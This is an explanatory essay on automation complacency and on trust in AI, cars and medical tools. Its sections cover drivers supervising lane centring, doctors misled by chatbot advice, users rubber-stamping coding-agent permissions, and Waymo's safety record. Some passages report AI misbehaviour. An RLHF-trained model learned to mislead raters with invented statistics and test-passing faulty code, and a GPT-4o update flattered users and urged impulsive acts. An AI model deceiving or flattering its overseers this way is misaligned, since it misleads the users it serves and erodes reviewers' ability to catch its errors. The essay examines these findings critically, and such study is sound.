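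The response times alone don't show where drivers' attention was, because a daydreaming driver would also be slow to press a button. The team also recorded brain activity and found no sign that drivers were less visually engaged under automation, or that they were making more mental effort. The experiment is good evidence that new users don't stop paying attention as soon as the car takes over, but weaker evidence that they concentrate harder. A researcher was also sitting in the car, which probably discouraged drivers from using their phones.

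Cameras recorded the drivers on their commutes, with nobody sitting beside them. The drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time and sensibly relied on it less in heavy traffic, roadworks or bad weather. But among those who got any attention warnings, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Most of the cars gave a warning when they detected too little force on the steering wheel, and one model did so when the driver looked away from the road.

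Whether the automation made people text more depends on the comparison. Drivers texted more with it on than when they drove manually on the same days. But they chose when to take over, and they tended to do so when the road was demanding, which is presumably also when they left their phones alone. Texting under automation was not significantly more common than on the one day a week when the researchers asked them not to use the automation at all. Texting increased over the weeks both under automation and in manual driving, so people may have been getting used to the car and the cameras.

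The same problem could exaggerate the gap between automated and manual driving in the Volvo trial, if those drivers also took over on the harder stretches. It is less likely to explain why they became much more disengaged over the month.

In both studies, drivers supervised the automation less closely as they got used to it, at least on easy roads. When they first got the car, drivers in the Volvo trial were about as engaged with the automation on as with it off, while drivers in the Utah study seemed to work harder with it on at first. The change was much larger in the Volvo trial, perhaps because it had ten drivers and one model of car, or because people take their hands off the wheel long before they stop watching the road.

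Neither study measured the share of failures that drivers would catch, which is needed for the formula. Researchers can't safely test this in real traffic by making a car steer towards a barrier. They can do so in a simulator, but drivers may be less careful there because a crash can't hurt them.

### Whether lane centring prevents crashes

Crash records show the combined result of better steering and weaker supervision, so researchers can use them without having to measure attention. The largest set comes from PARTS, a partnership between American regulators and carmakers. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It examined crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, which lane systems should prevent.

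| Equipment | Fall in all road-departure crashes | Fall in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning only | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Lane centring had no clear effect beyond that of lane keeping, while automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 49%. An earlier analysis of the same vehicles, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), also found that lane systems had small effects, which varied with the speed limit.

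IIHS (2024) reached a similar conclusion from insurance claims and police reports on Nissan and BMW cars. The claims showed no additional benefit from partial automation in either make. The police reports at first seemed to show a large benefit for the Nissan Rogue. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with partial automation had 62% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. Rogues with partial automation also ran out of their lane 44% less often.

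Jessica Cicchino, who led the analysis, then found that the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch partial automation on. Below 37 mph, Nissan's lane centring doesn't work unless the car is following another vehicle. The benefit was greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. The headlights, or some other difference between the cars or their owners, probably explain much of the fall in crashes.

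Complacency may cancel out the benefit of lane centring, but two other explanations also fit the data. The first is that lane centring may have little benefit to begin with. HLDI, the insurance-data institute that works with IIHS, notes that lane-departure systems had not consistently reduced insurance losses, so it would not expect much from lane centring either. The second is that drivers may use the system too little for its effect to show. None of these studies could determine whether it was on at the time of a crash. If lane centring prevented 20% of road-departure crashes while it was on, and drivers had it on for a quarter of their miles, total road-departure crashes would fall by only about 5%. A harmful effect of the same size would be equally hard to detect.

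The crash data make a large overall benefit from partial automation unlikely and don't show a large overall harm. Ian Reagan, who led the Volvo trial, told IIHS in 2020 that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash they had examined. This shows that complacency can contribute to fatal crashes, but not how often it does, because investigators don't examine the trips on which a driver looked away and nothing happened.

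### Doctors who work with AI

To catch a mistake, a supervisor has to look at the right moment and recognise it. If a doctor looks carefully at 80% of cases and recognises 75% of the errors in them, the doctor catches 60% of all the errors. Complacency lowers the first percentage, and deskilling, which is the loss of a skill because a machine does the work instead, lowers the second.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the team compared these with examinations from the three months before it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell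 from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics did 795 of the study's examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Such systems usually raise detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The study is a reason to test for deskilling properly, but it can't show how much of the fall came from lost skill. Doctors used to the AI's highlighting may also have searched the screen less actively when it was off, and that lapse of attention might be quicker to reverse than lost skill.

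The evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors is stronger. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received only correct recommendations. All 44 doctors had already taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

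The experiment had no group of doctors working without the chatbot, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better alone. The chatbot was also wrong in half of all cases, which is much worse than a hospital would knowingly accept. But the errors got through even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice, so a hospital can't count on a doctor's review to remove most of an AI system's mistakes.

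### Approving what an AI agent does

AI coding agents can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before each step unless the user lets them act without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

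Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may be less complacent than they seem. Anthropic thinks people stop approving each step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users catch as many mistakes. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

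*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve approval. A developer could measure how carefully users read by mixing in harmless requests that any careful reader would refuse and counting how many are approved. Still, someone who has approved dozens of reasonable requests in an afternoon is in much the same position as the volunteers with the constant software. They have other work to do, and approving a request without reading it almost never causes trouble.

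A permission prompt can therefore provide much less protection than it appears to, and adding more prompts can make people check less. Suppose users refuse 90% of dangerous requests when an AI agent rarely asks for permission. If the agent starts asking about trivial steps too, so that requests are ten times as frequent, and users respond by reading only one in five, they can refuse at most 20% of the dangerous ones.

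### When checking less makes sense

Moray and Inagaki (2000) object in *Attention and complacency* that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly among several gauges would sometimes be looking at the fuel when an engine gauge moved. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people ought to look and show that they looked less often.

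How often they ought to look depends on what a check costs and what it saves. A check is worth making if

$$\text{failure rate} \times \text{share caught} \times \text{cost of a failure} > \text{cost of the check}$$

Suppose an agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, a check catches 90% of the errors, and each check takes 20 seconds of a user's time, worth 20 cents. If the agent is renaming files and a mistake takes $6 worth of time to fix, a check saves about half a cent on average, so the user should let the agent work unchecked. If the agent is making payments and a mistake costs $5,000, a check saves $4.50 on average and is worth the 20 cents. Even if the agent became five times more reliable, checking a payment would still save 90 cents.

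When an agent has always named files correctly, a user can sensibly stop checking the file names, but a user who stops checking payments because of that record has become complacent. How much to check depends on the harm an error could do as well as on the agent's reliability. Users see the reliability every day, but they may not see the harm until a serious failure happens.

Breast-cancer screening in Sweden shows that people can check less without doing worse. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, an AI system estimated each woman's risk, and only the high-risk images went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Final results in *The Lancet* (2026) showed that cancers appearing between screenings, many of which screening had missed, were no more common than with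 standard reading (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). Unlike a radiologist who gradually starts to skim, the hospitals decided in advance where to reduce checking and then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings.

The calculation leaves out two benefits of checking. Checking keeps people in practice, so a check that isn't worthwhile for the current case may be worthwhile because it prepares them for a later one. It can also protect other people. A driver who considers only their own risk will watch the road less than pedestrians would want.

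Drivers also have fewer ways to save effort than users of software agents. Someone who lets an agent rename files can check the results at the end of the day and undo any mistakes. A car that steers towards a barrier may leave its driver a second or two to react, so the driver has to keep watching for the whole journey. When nothing goes wrong, constant watching is the kind of checking that people find hardest to keep up.

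## What happens when an AI system is trained on people's sense of safety

The supervisors in those studies relaxed because a system had mostly worked. People also relax because of how a system looks and sounds, which a developer can usually change more easily than how often it fails. A developer who trains a system on people's ratings may make it more reassuring without meaning to, because the training rewards anything that raises the ratings.

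### Two ways to raise a rating

How safe people feel depends partly on the actual hazard, since passengers notice when a car brakes late and programmers notice when their code crashes. It also depends on signals such as a confident tone, a long explanation, a smooth ride or a "safety checked" label. People respond to these signals because they often accompany real safety.

Suppose a driverless-taxi company's taxis injure 20 people per million trips, and it has two ways to spend $1 million. These figures are invented.

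| What $100,000 buys | Injuries per million trips | Average passenger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection of hazards | 1 fewer | Up 0.02 |
| A smoother ride and calm announcements | No change | Up 0.08 |

Detection raises the rating only slightly because few passengers come close to an injury. If the company spends everything on detection, it prevents 10 injuries per million trips and the rating rises by 0.2, compared with no injuries prevented and a rise of 0.8 if it spends everything on reassurance. A company that considers only ratings will choose reassurance, and training a system to raise its ratings will favor reassurance too.

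More generally, suppose a unit of hazard reduction costs *c*ₕ and raises the rating by *a*, while a unit of reassurance costs *c*ₛ and raises it by *b*. Reassurance is the better buy when

$$\frac{b}{c_s} > \frac{a}{c_h}$$

Now suppose the company audits its taxis by counting injuries, and adds *v* points to the score for each injury per million trips that it prevents. Hazard reduction becomes the better buy when

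$$\frac{a + v}{c_h} > \frac{b}{c_s}$$

The two costs are equal in this example, so *v* must exceed 0.06. If *v* is 0.1, spending the whole budget on detection gives a score of 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for reassurance, so the same optimizer with the same budget now prevents ten injuries per million trips.

The audit has to find most of the injuries to have this effect. If the company hears about only one in ten, preventing an injury adds an average of 0.01 points instead of 0.1, and reassurance again adds more. Injury data also accumulates slowly. In 100,000 trips, the company would expect two injuries without the better detection and one with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the same period, it could collect tens of thousands of ratings.

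Real companies would probably spend money on both, since the first improvement to the ride is likely to please passengers more than the tenth. Reassurance can also be harmful in itself. If calm announcements led enough passengers to leave their seat belts off, both injuries and ratings would rise.

Training a language model to sound certain may require changing it less than training it to be correct. A few words can make an answer sound certain, but making it correct may require knowledge the model doesn't have.

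### Whether ratings make wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, now long out of date, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method based on people's preferences. The models did two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

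People then judged whether the outputs were correct, and earned more money for accurate judgments. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The two versions of the story task used different reward models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

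| Task and source of the reward | Rise in outputs people accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before, but the wrong answers had become harder to spot. This wasn't because the evaluators had become lazier, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read, so students relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues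 rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward model received none of the story, so its rewards could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information.

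The researchers then re-ran the version based on general preferences, with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This makes the original result a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. It doesn't rule out the problem, because Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the test on people. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly this shows up in standard training.

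The difference between the two results can be explained by how the model could most easily increase its reward. When the whole story was available, the easier way was to be right, but when most of it was missing, the model had no way to be right and could only become more persuasive. Some advice about danger is closer to the case where most of the story is missing. For example, neither a chatbot answering a question about chest pain nor the rater reading its answer has seen the patient's test results.

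### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, made the chatbot much more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them instead of giving honest advice. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

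OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the chatbot felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded. If flattery had raised those ratings, the update would have looked better in the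 trial.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice goes wrong quickly enough for the user to notice, but it won't help users who never find out that the advice was bad.

An experiment from November 2026, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), shows how much approval an AI can lose by refusing to give in to a user. It compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. On neutral questions, all four were right 53% to 54% of the time. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the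 time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. The objective version averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one. A developer who followed these ratings would have a reason to make an objective assistant more agreeable, but little reason to make an already agreeable one sycophantic.

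Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. People may also have disliked the objective version's tone. If so, a warmer assistant could be just as accurate without losing their trust. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the emails were about equally good across versions.

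Flattery does the most damage when the user is already mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which graders compared answers from a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic assistant. On questions that rested on a misconception, graders judged the more sycophantic answer more accurate 23% of the time and the less sycophantic one 68% of the time. On open questions the figures were 45% and 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most users may therefore see little wrong with a flattering assistant, while it does the most harm to someone who is wrongly sure that their chest pain is only indigestion.

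### Reassurance and what people do next

A chatbot that comforts people may change what they do as well as how they feel. Naveed and Fain describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which participants who got sycophantic advice about conflicts with other people became more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, people who discussed politics with an agreeable chatbot became more extreme and certain. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), they also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. People trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, so a developer would have seen no sign of a problem in their ratings.

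These results are only indirect evidence about comforting someone who is afraid. The researchers measured beliefs and intentions, and someone who says they won't apologise may still apologise a week later. Telling people they are right in a quarrel is also different from calming them down. Reassurance could do a lot of good, for example by helping a panicking person describe their symptoms more clearly.

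To find out whether a chatbot makes people safer or only makes them feel safer, researchers would have to follow them after the conversation. Among people who asked about chest pain, for example, they could check how many of those who needed a hospital went to one, and how many of the others stayed at home without worrying. A chatbot that reassured everyone might get excellent ratings from both groups, including from people who needed a hospital but stayed at home because of what it said.

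### Confidence that comes from presentation

People take presentation as evidence of quality even when an AI system hasn't been trained on ratings. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read an AI system's answers and estimate how likely each was to be right. In one set of experiments, some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a phrase expressing the model's confidence.

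Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the bare phrase. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that didn't reach the reader.

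People were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure", so wording can also give them a real warning. The participants mostly knew little about the topics, and those who judged short trivia answers were told not to look them up. An expert could use a long explanation to find the mistake in it. But people often ask chatbots about things they know little about, and extra words take almost no effort to produce.

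Computer code can give a similar false impression, because insecure code often runs normally. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people five programming tasks in which it was easy to leave a security hole, such as encrypting a message or adding a user's details to a database. The 33 people with an AI assistant wrote insecure code more often than the 14 without one on four of the five tasks, and were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

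The groups were small, two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and the assistant used Codex, a model that is now obsolete. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment from the same period by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing in C made only 10% more security bugs with an assistant than without one. The Stanford team's own C task gave mixed results, so the choice of language may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

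The same review cites a 2023 replication of an earlier test of AI code suggestions, which found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. If assistants keep improving and programmers' confidence stays the same, that confidence will become better justified. To see whether that has happened, researchers have to measure both how secure the code is and how secure programmers believe it is, as the Stanford team did.

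In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people using AI agents. They found that 97.0% trusted AI agents, but only 8.6% noticed the danger that the researchers had built into the tasks. The trust may be reasonable in general, since agents usually do what people ask. But when nearly everyone trusts agents, a survey of trust is almost useless for identifying a dangerous one.

### What a rating of one answer leaves out

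Someone who rates an answer can only judge the answer they got. They don't know whether the system would have been right if they had asked again or changed the question slightly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The average score for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right on each of four tries.

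If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The real figure is much higher because mistakes cluster in certain kinds of question. Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions that depend on seeing a picture correctly. A user who rarely uploads pictures could rate the model highly for months and then rely on it for a task it often gets wrong.

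The team built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had failed, so models may fail less often in everyday use. But the gap between solving a group of questions at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. A developer who collected only one rating per answer would miss most of this variation.

### Cars that talk and cars that ride smoothly

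Carmakers including NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already put animated assistants in their cars, mostly for things like entertainment. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) expects these assistants to start talking about the driving too, as research prototypes do. Most such assistants are separate from the software that drives the car. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the assistant may have to guess from what the car did, as another passenger would, but it answers as though it were the driver.

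Studies that Hardin reviews found that human-like assistants make people trust a car more and can make drivers rely on it too much. A friendly voice can therefore make passengers feel safer without changing how the car drives. Giving the driving and entertainment systems separate voices may not be enough to correct this impression, since one experiment that did so found no significant difference in trust. Hardin proposes a research agenda and doesn't measure how much harm the mistaken impression causes.

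Connecting the assistant to the driving software would let it give more accurate answers, but could also let passengers' feelings affect the driving. Hardin imagines a passenger who complains that the car is too cautious, and the car then starts cutting off other traffic. The passenger might give the ride a better rating, but the drivers of the other cars wouldn't get to rate it.

Developers could cause a milder version of this by tuning a self-driving car to its passengers' comfort. The NAVSIM driving score gives weights of 5 to avoiding imminent collisions, 5 to progress and 2 to comfort. Suppose a van pulls out, and the car can either brake hard and leave plenty of room, or brake gently and pass so close that it fails the check for imminent collisions. Neither path is predicted to end in a crash, and both make the same progress. If passengers complain about hard braking, the developer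 might raise the weight on comfort from 2 to 6, and the gentler, closer pass would then score higher.

| | Brakes hard, leaves room | Brakes gently, passes close |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a comfort weight of 2 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Score with a comfort weight of 6 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 11/16 = 0.69 |

With the new weight, the planner chooses the near miss. It would still reject a path that it predicted would end in a collision, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a car that passes closer to vans has less room for error.

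Passengers are right to dislike hard braking, because it often means the car detected something late. A car that detects a van early can brake gently and still leave room. The developer can stop the complaints by improving the car's detection or by giving comfort more weight, and passengers' ratings may rise by the same amount either way.

### When ratings do reveal hazards

Developers who ignored ratings would lose a lot of useful information. Even in its account of the failed update, OpenAI says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Cyclists usually feel less safe on the more dangerous of two roads. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people's judgments of whether a program worked correlated at 0.49 with whether it did, far better than guessing.

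Ratings can become less informative once a developer trains on them. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Users spot and mark down 20 of the wrong answers, and they also mark down 10 right answers they don't like. The developer then trains the chatbot to avoid being marked down, and it becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate.

| | Before training | After training |
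|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers marked down | 20 | 5 |
| Right answers marked down | 10 | 10 |
| All thumbs-downs | 30 | 15 |
| Share of thumbs-downs that point to a wrong answer | 67% | 33% |

Complaints have halved, but the chatbot is wrong as often as before, and the remaining complaints are a worse guide to its mistakes. Even before training, users missed 30 of the 50 wrong answers, so a lack of complaints was never good evidence that the answers were right.

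Ratings are most useful when people can see the hazard themselves or find out what happened before they rate. A passenger can tell that a car stopped late, but cannot easily tell that it failed to detect a pedestrian in the dark. Similarly, a programmer can tell that a program crashed, but cannot easily see a flaw in its encryption.

A track record also helps people judge an AI system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for answers that were sometimes true and sometimes false. The researchers found no sign that people were easier to persuade of the true ones, but assistants that had been helpful on earlier questions persuaded people more than those that had been unhelpful. People had learned something about which assistant to trust, even though they couldn't tell when it was wrong. A rating given after months of seeing how a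 system's advice turned out should therefore be worth more than one given right after reading an answer.

How the developer responds to complaints also matters. If a taxi company only trains its cars to get fewer complaints about late stops, it may end up with cars that still stop late, but more smoothly. If it reviews recordings of the trips that drew complaints, it can find out what the cars failed to detect, fix that, and check whether they now stop with more room.

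## When people fear a system that is safer than the alternative

Training on ratings can make people trust a system too much, but people can also trust a safer system too little and keep using a more dangerous alternative. A driverless taxi prevents no injuries if everyone is too nervous to get in. So even a designer who cares only about preventing injuries has a reason to care how safe people feel.

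The benefit of a safer system depends on how much people use it:

$$\text{total harm avoided} = \text{share of use} \times \text{reduction per use}$$

A driverless car that cuts injuries by 80% but accounts for 10% of travel prevents 8% of all injuries. One that cuts them by 50% and accounts for 40% of travel prevents 20%. The first car would have to reach 25% of travel to prevent as many.

The formula holds only if each driverless mile replaces a mile of ordinary driving, but taxis drive some miles empty. If a taxi covers 1.4 miles for every mile a passenger travels, an 80% reduction in risk per vehicle mile becomes 72% per passenger mile. New trips also add risk, but for a car that is 80% safer, they would cancel the benefit only if they added four miles of travel for each mile of human driving replaced. Passengers who would otherwise have taken a train could still be in more danger.

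### What frightened people do instead

After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although flying was much safer per mile. In 2004, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the extra driving caused about 350 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of people killed on board the four hijacked planes. The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon later estimated 327 additional deaths per month for the same period.

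Both estimates depend on a projection of how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. Peltzman's work on car safety rules had a similar weakness. About 3,500 people a month were dying on American roads, so Gigerenzer's figure is a rise of only about 3%. Other researchers blamed stress more than extra driving, because fatal crashes rose most in the north-east, near the attacks. Fear of flying probably did kill some people, but estimates of how many could be wrong by a factor of several.

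Avoiding cycling can also do more harm than it prevents. Johan de Hartog and colleagues estimated in 2010 that Dutch adults who switched from driving to cycling for short daily trips would gain 3 to 14 months of life from the exercise, but lose 5 to 9 days to crashes and up to 40 days to polluted air. Even if cycling were five times as dangerous, crashes would take at most 45 days, about half the lowest estimate of the gain from exercise.

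This changes the earlier choice between a canal path and a slightly safer street. If a nervous person would cycle on the canal path but would drive rather than cycle on the street, the path may be better for their health despite its higher injury risk. A planner that compares only injuries per trip will miss this because it leaves out the possibility that the person will drive instead.

### Waymo's safety record

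Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-documented record of any driverless system. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that Waymo calculates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives the often-quoted figure of 94% fewer over more than 220 million miles, which covers driving up to March.

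Other analyses used different data and comparison groups. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo's own researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles, and the second covered 56.7 million and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a liability claims study that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. The most independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

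| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Injury crashes or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, current figures | 271.3 million | All drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer |
| Waymo researchers, first paper | 7.1 million | All drivers in the same areas | 80% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Drivers of newer cars | 90% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | All drivers in the same places and years | 81% fewer |

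From 2021 to 2024, the years IIHS studied, self-driving car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS therefore counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and it couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish their mileage.

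"All drivers" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Including them makes sense for a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo replaces some of its traffic, but a sober, careful driver who takes a Waymo instead of driving would reduce their risk by less than 82%. The comparison with newer cars accounts for the age of the vehicle but not the state of the driver.

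Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, and its cars haven't driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. Even so, there is very strong evidence that they injure far fewer people on city streets.

### Public fear, and what riders learn

In an early 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. The question was about self-driving vehicles in general, so it doesn't show how many people would refuse to ride in a Waymo.

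Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who has argued publicly for driverless cars, writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people who have ridden in one are far more confident in the technology. Slotkin thinks exposure brings people's fear into line with the actual risk. Some of the difference must come from who chooses to ride, since frightened people mostly avoid it. A company could measure the effect of riding by offering free trips to a random half of a group of non-riders and surveying the whole group afterwards.

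People also learn very little about serious crashes from riding. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, someone who took 1,000 five-mile trips would have about a one in a thousand chance of being in one. A thousand rides would therefore feel much the same in a car that had serious crashes as often as human drivers do. Riders may be right to feel safe, but they can't establish that from their own rides.

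### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. Waymo set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

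The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars kept operating for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. the cars began sending requests faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, and the traffic behind them got worse. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

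Waymo's cars looked terrible in the videos that Fortune (2025) described. Some stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing, and others were stuck in the middle of an intersection while drivers swerved around them. The videos didn't show the more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of those stops, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

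No Waymo crashed and nobody was injured, according to Slotkin. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin that the gap between how the cars performed and how they looked "isn't a performance problem; it's an interpretation problem".

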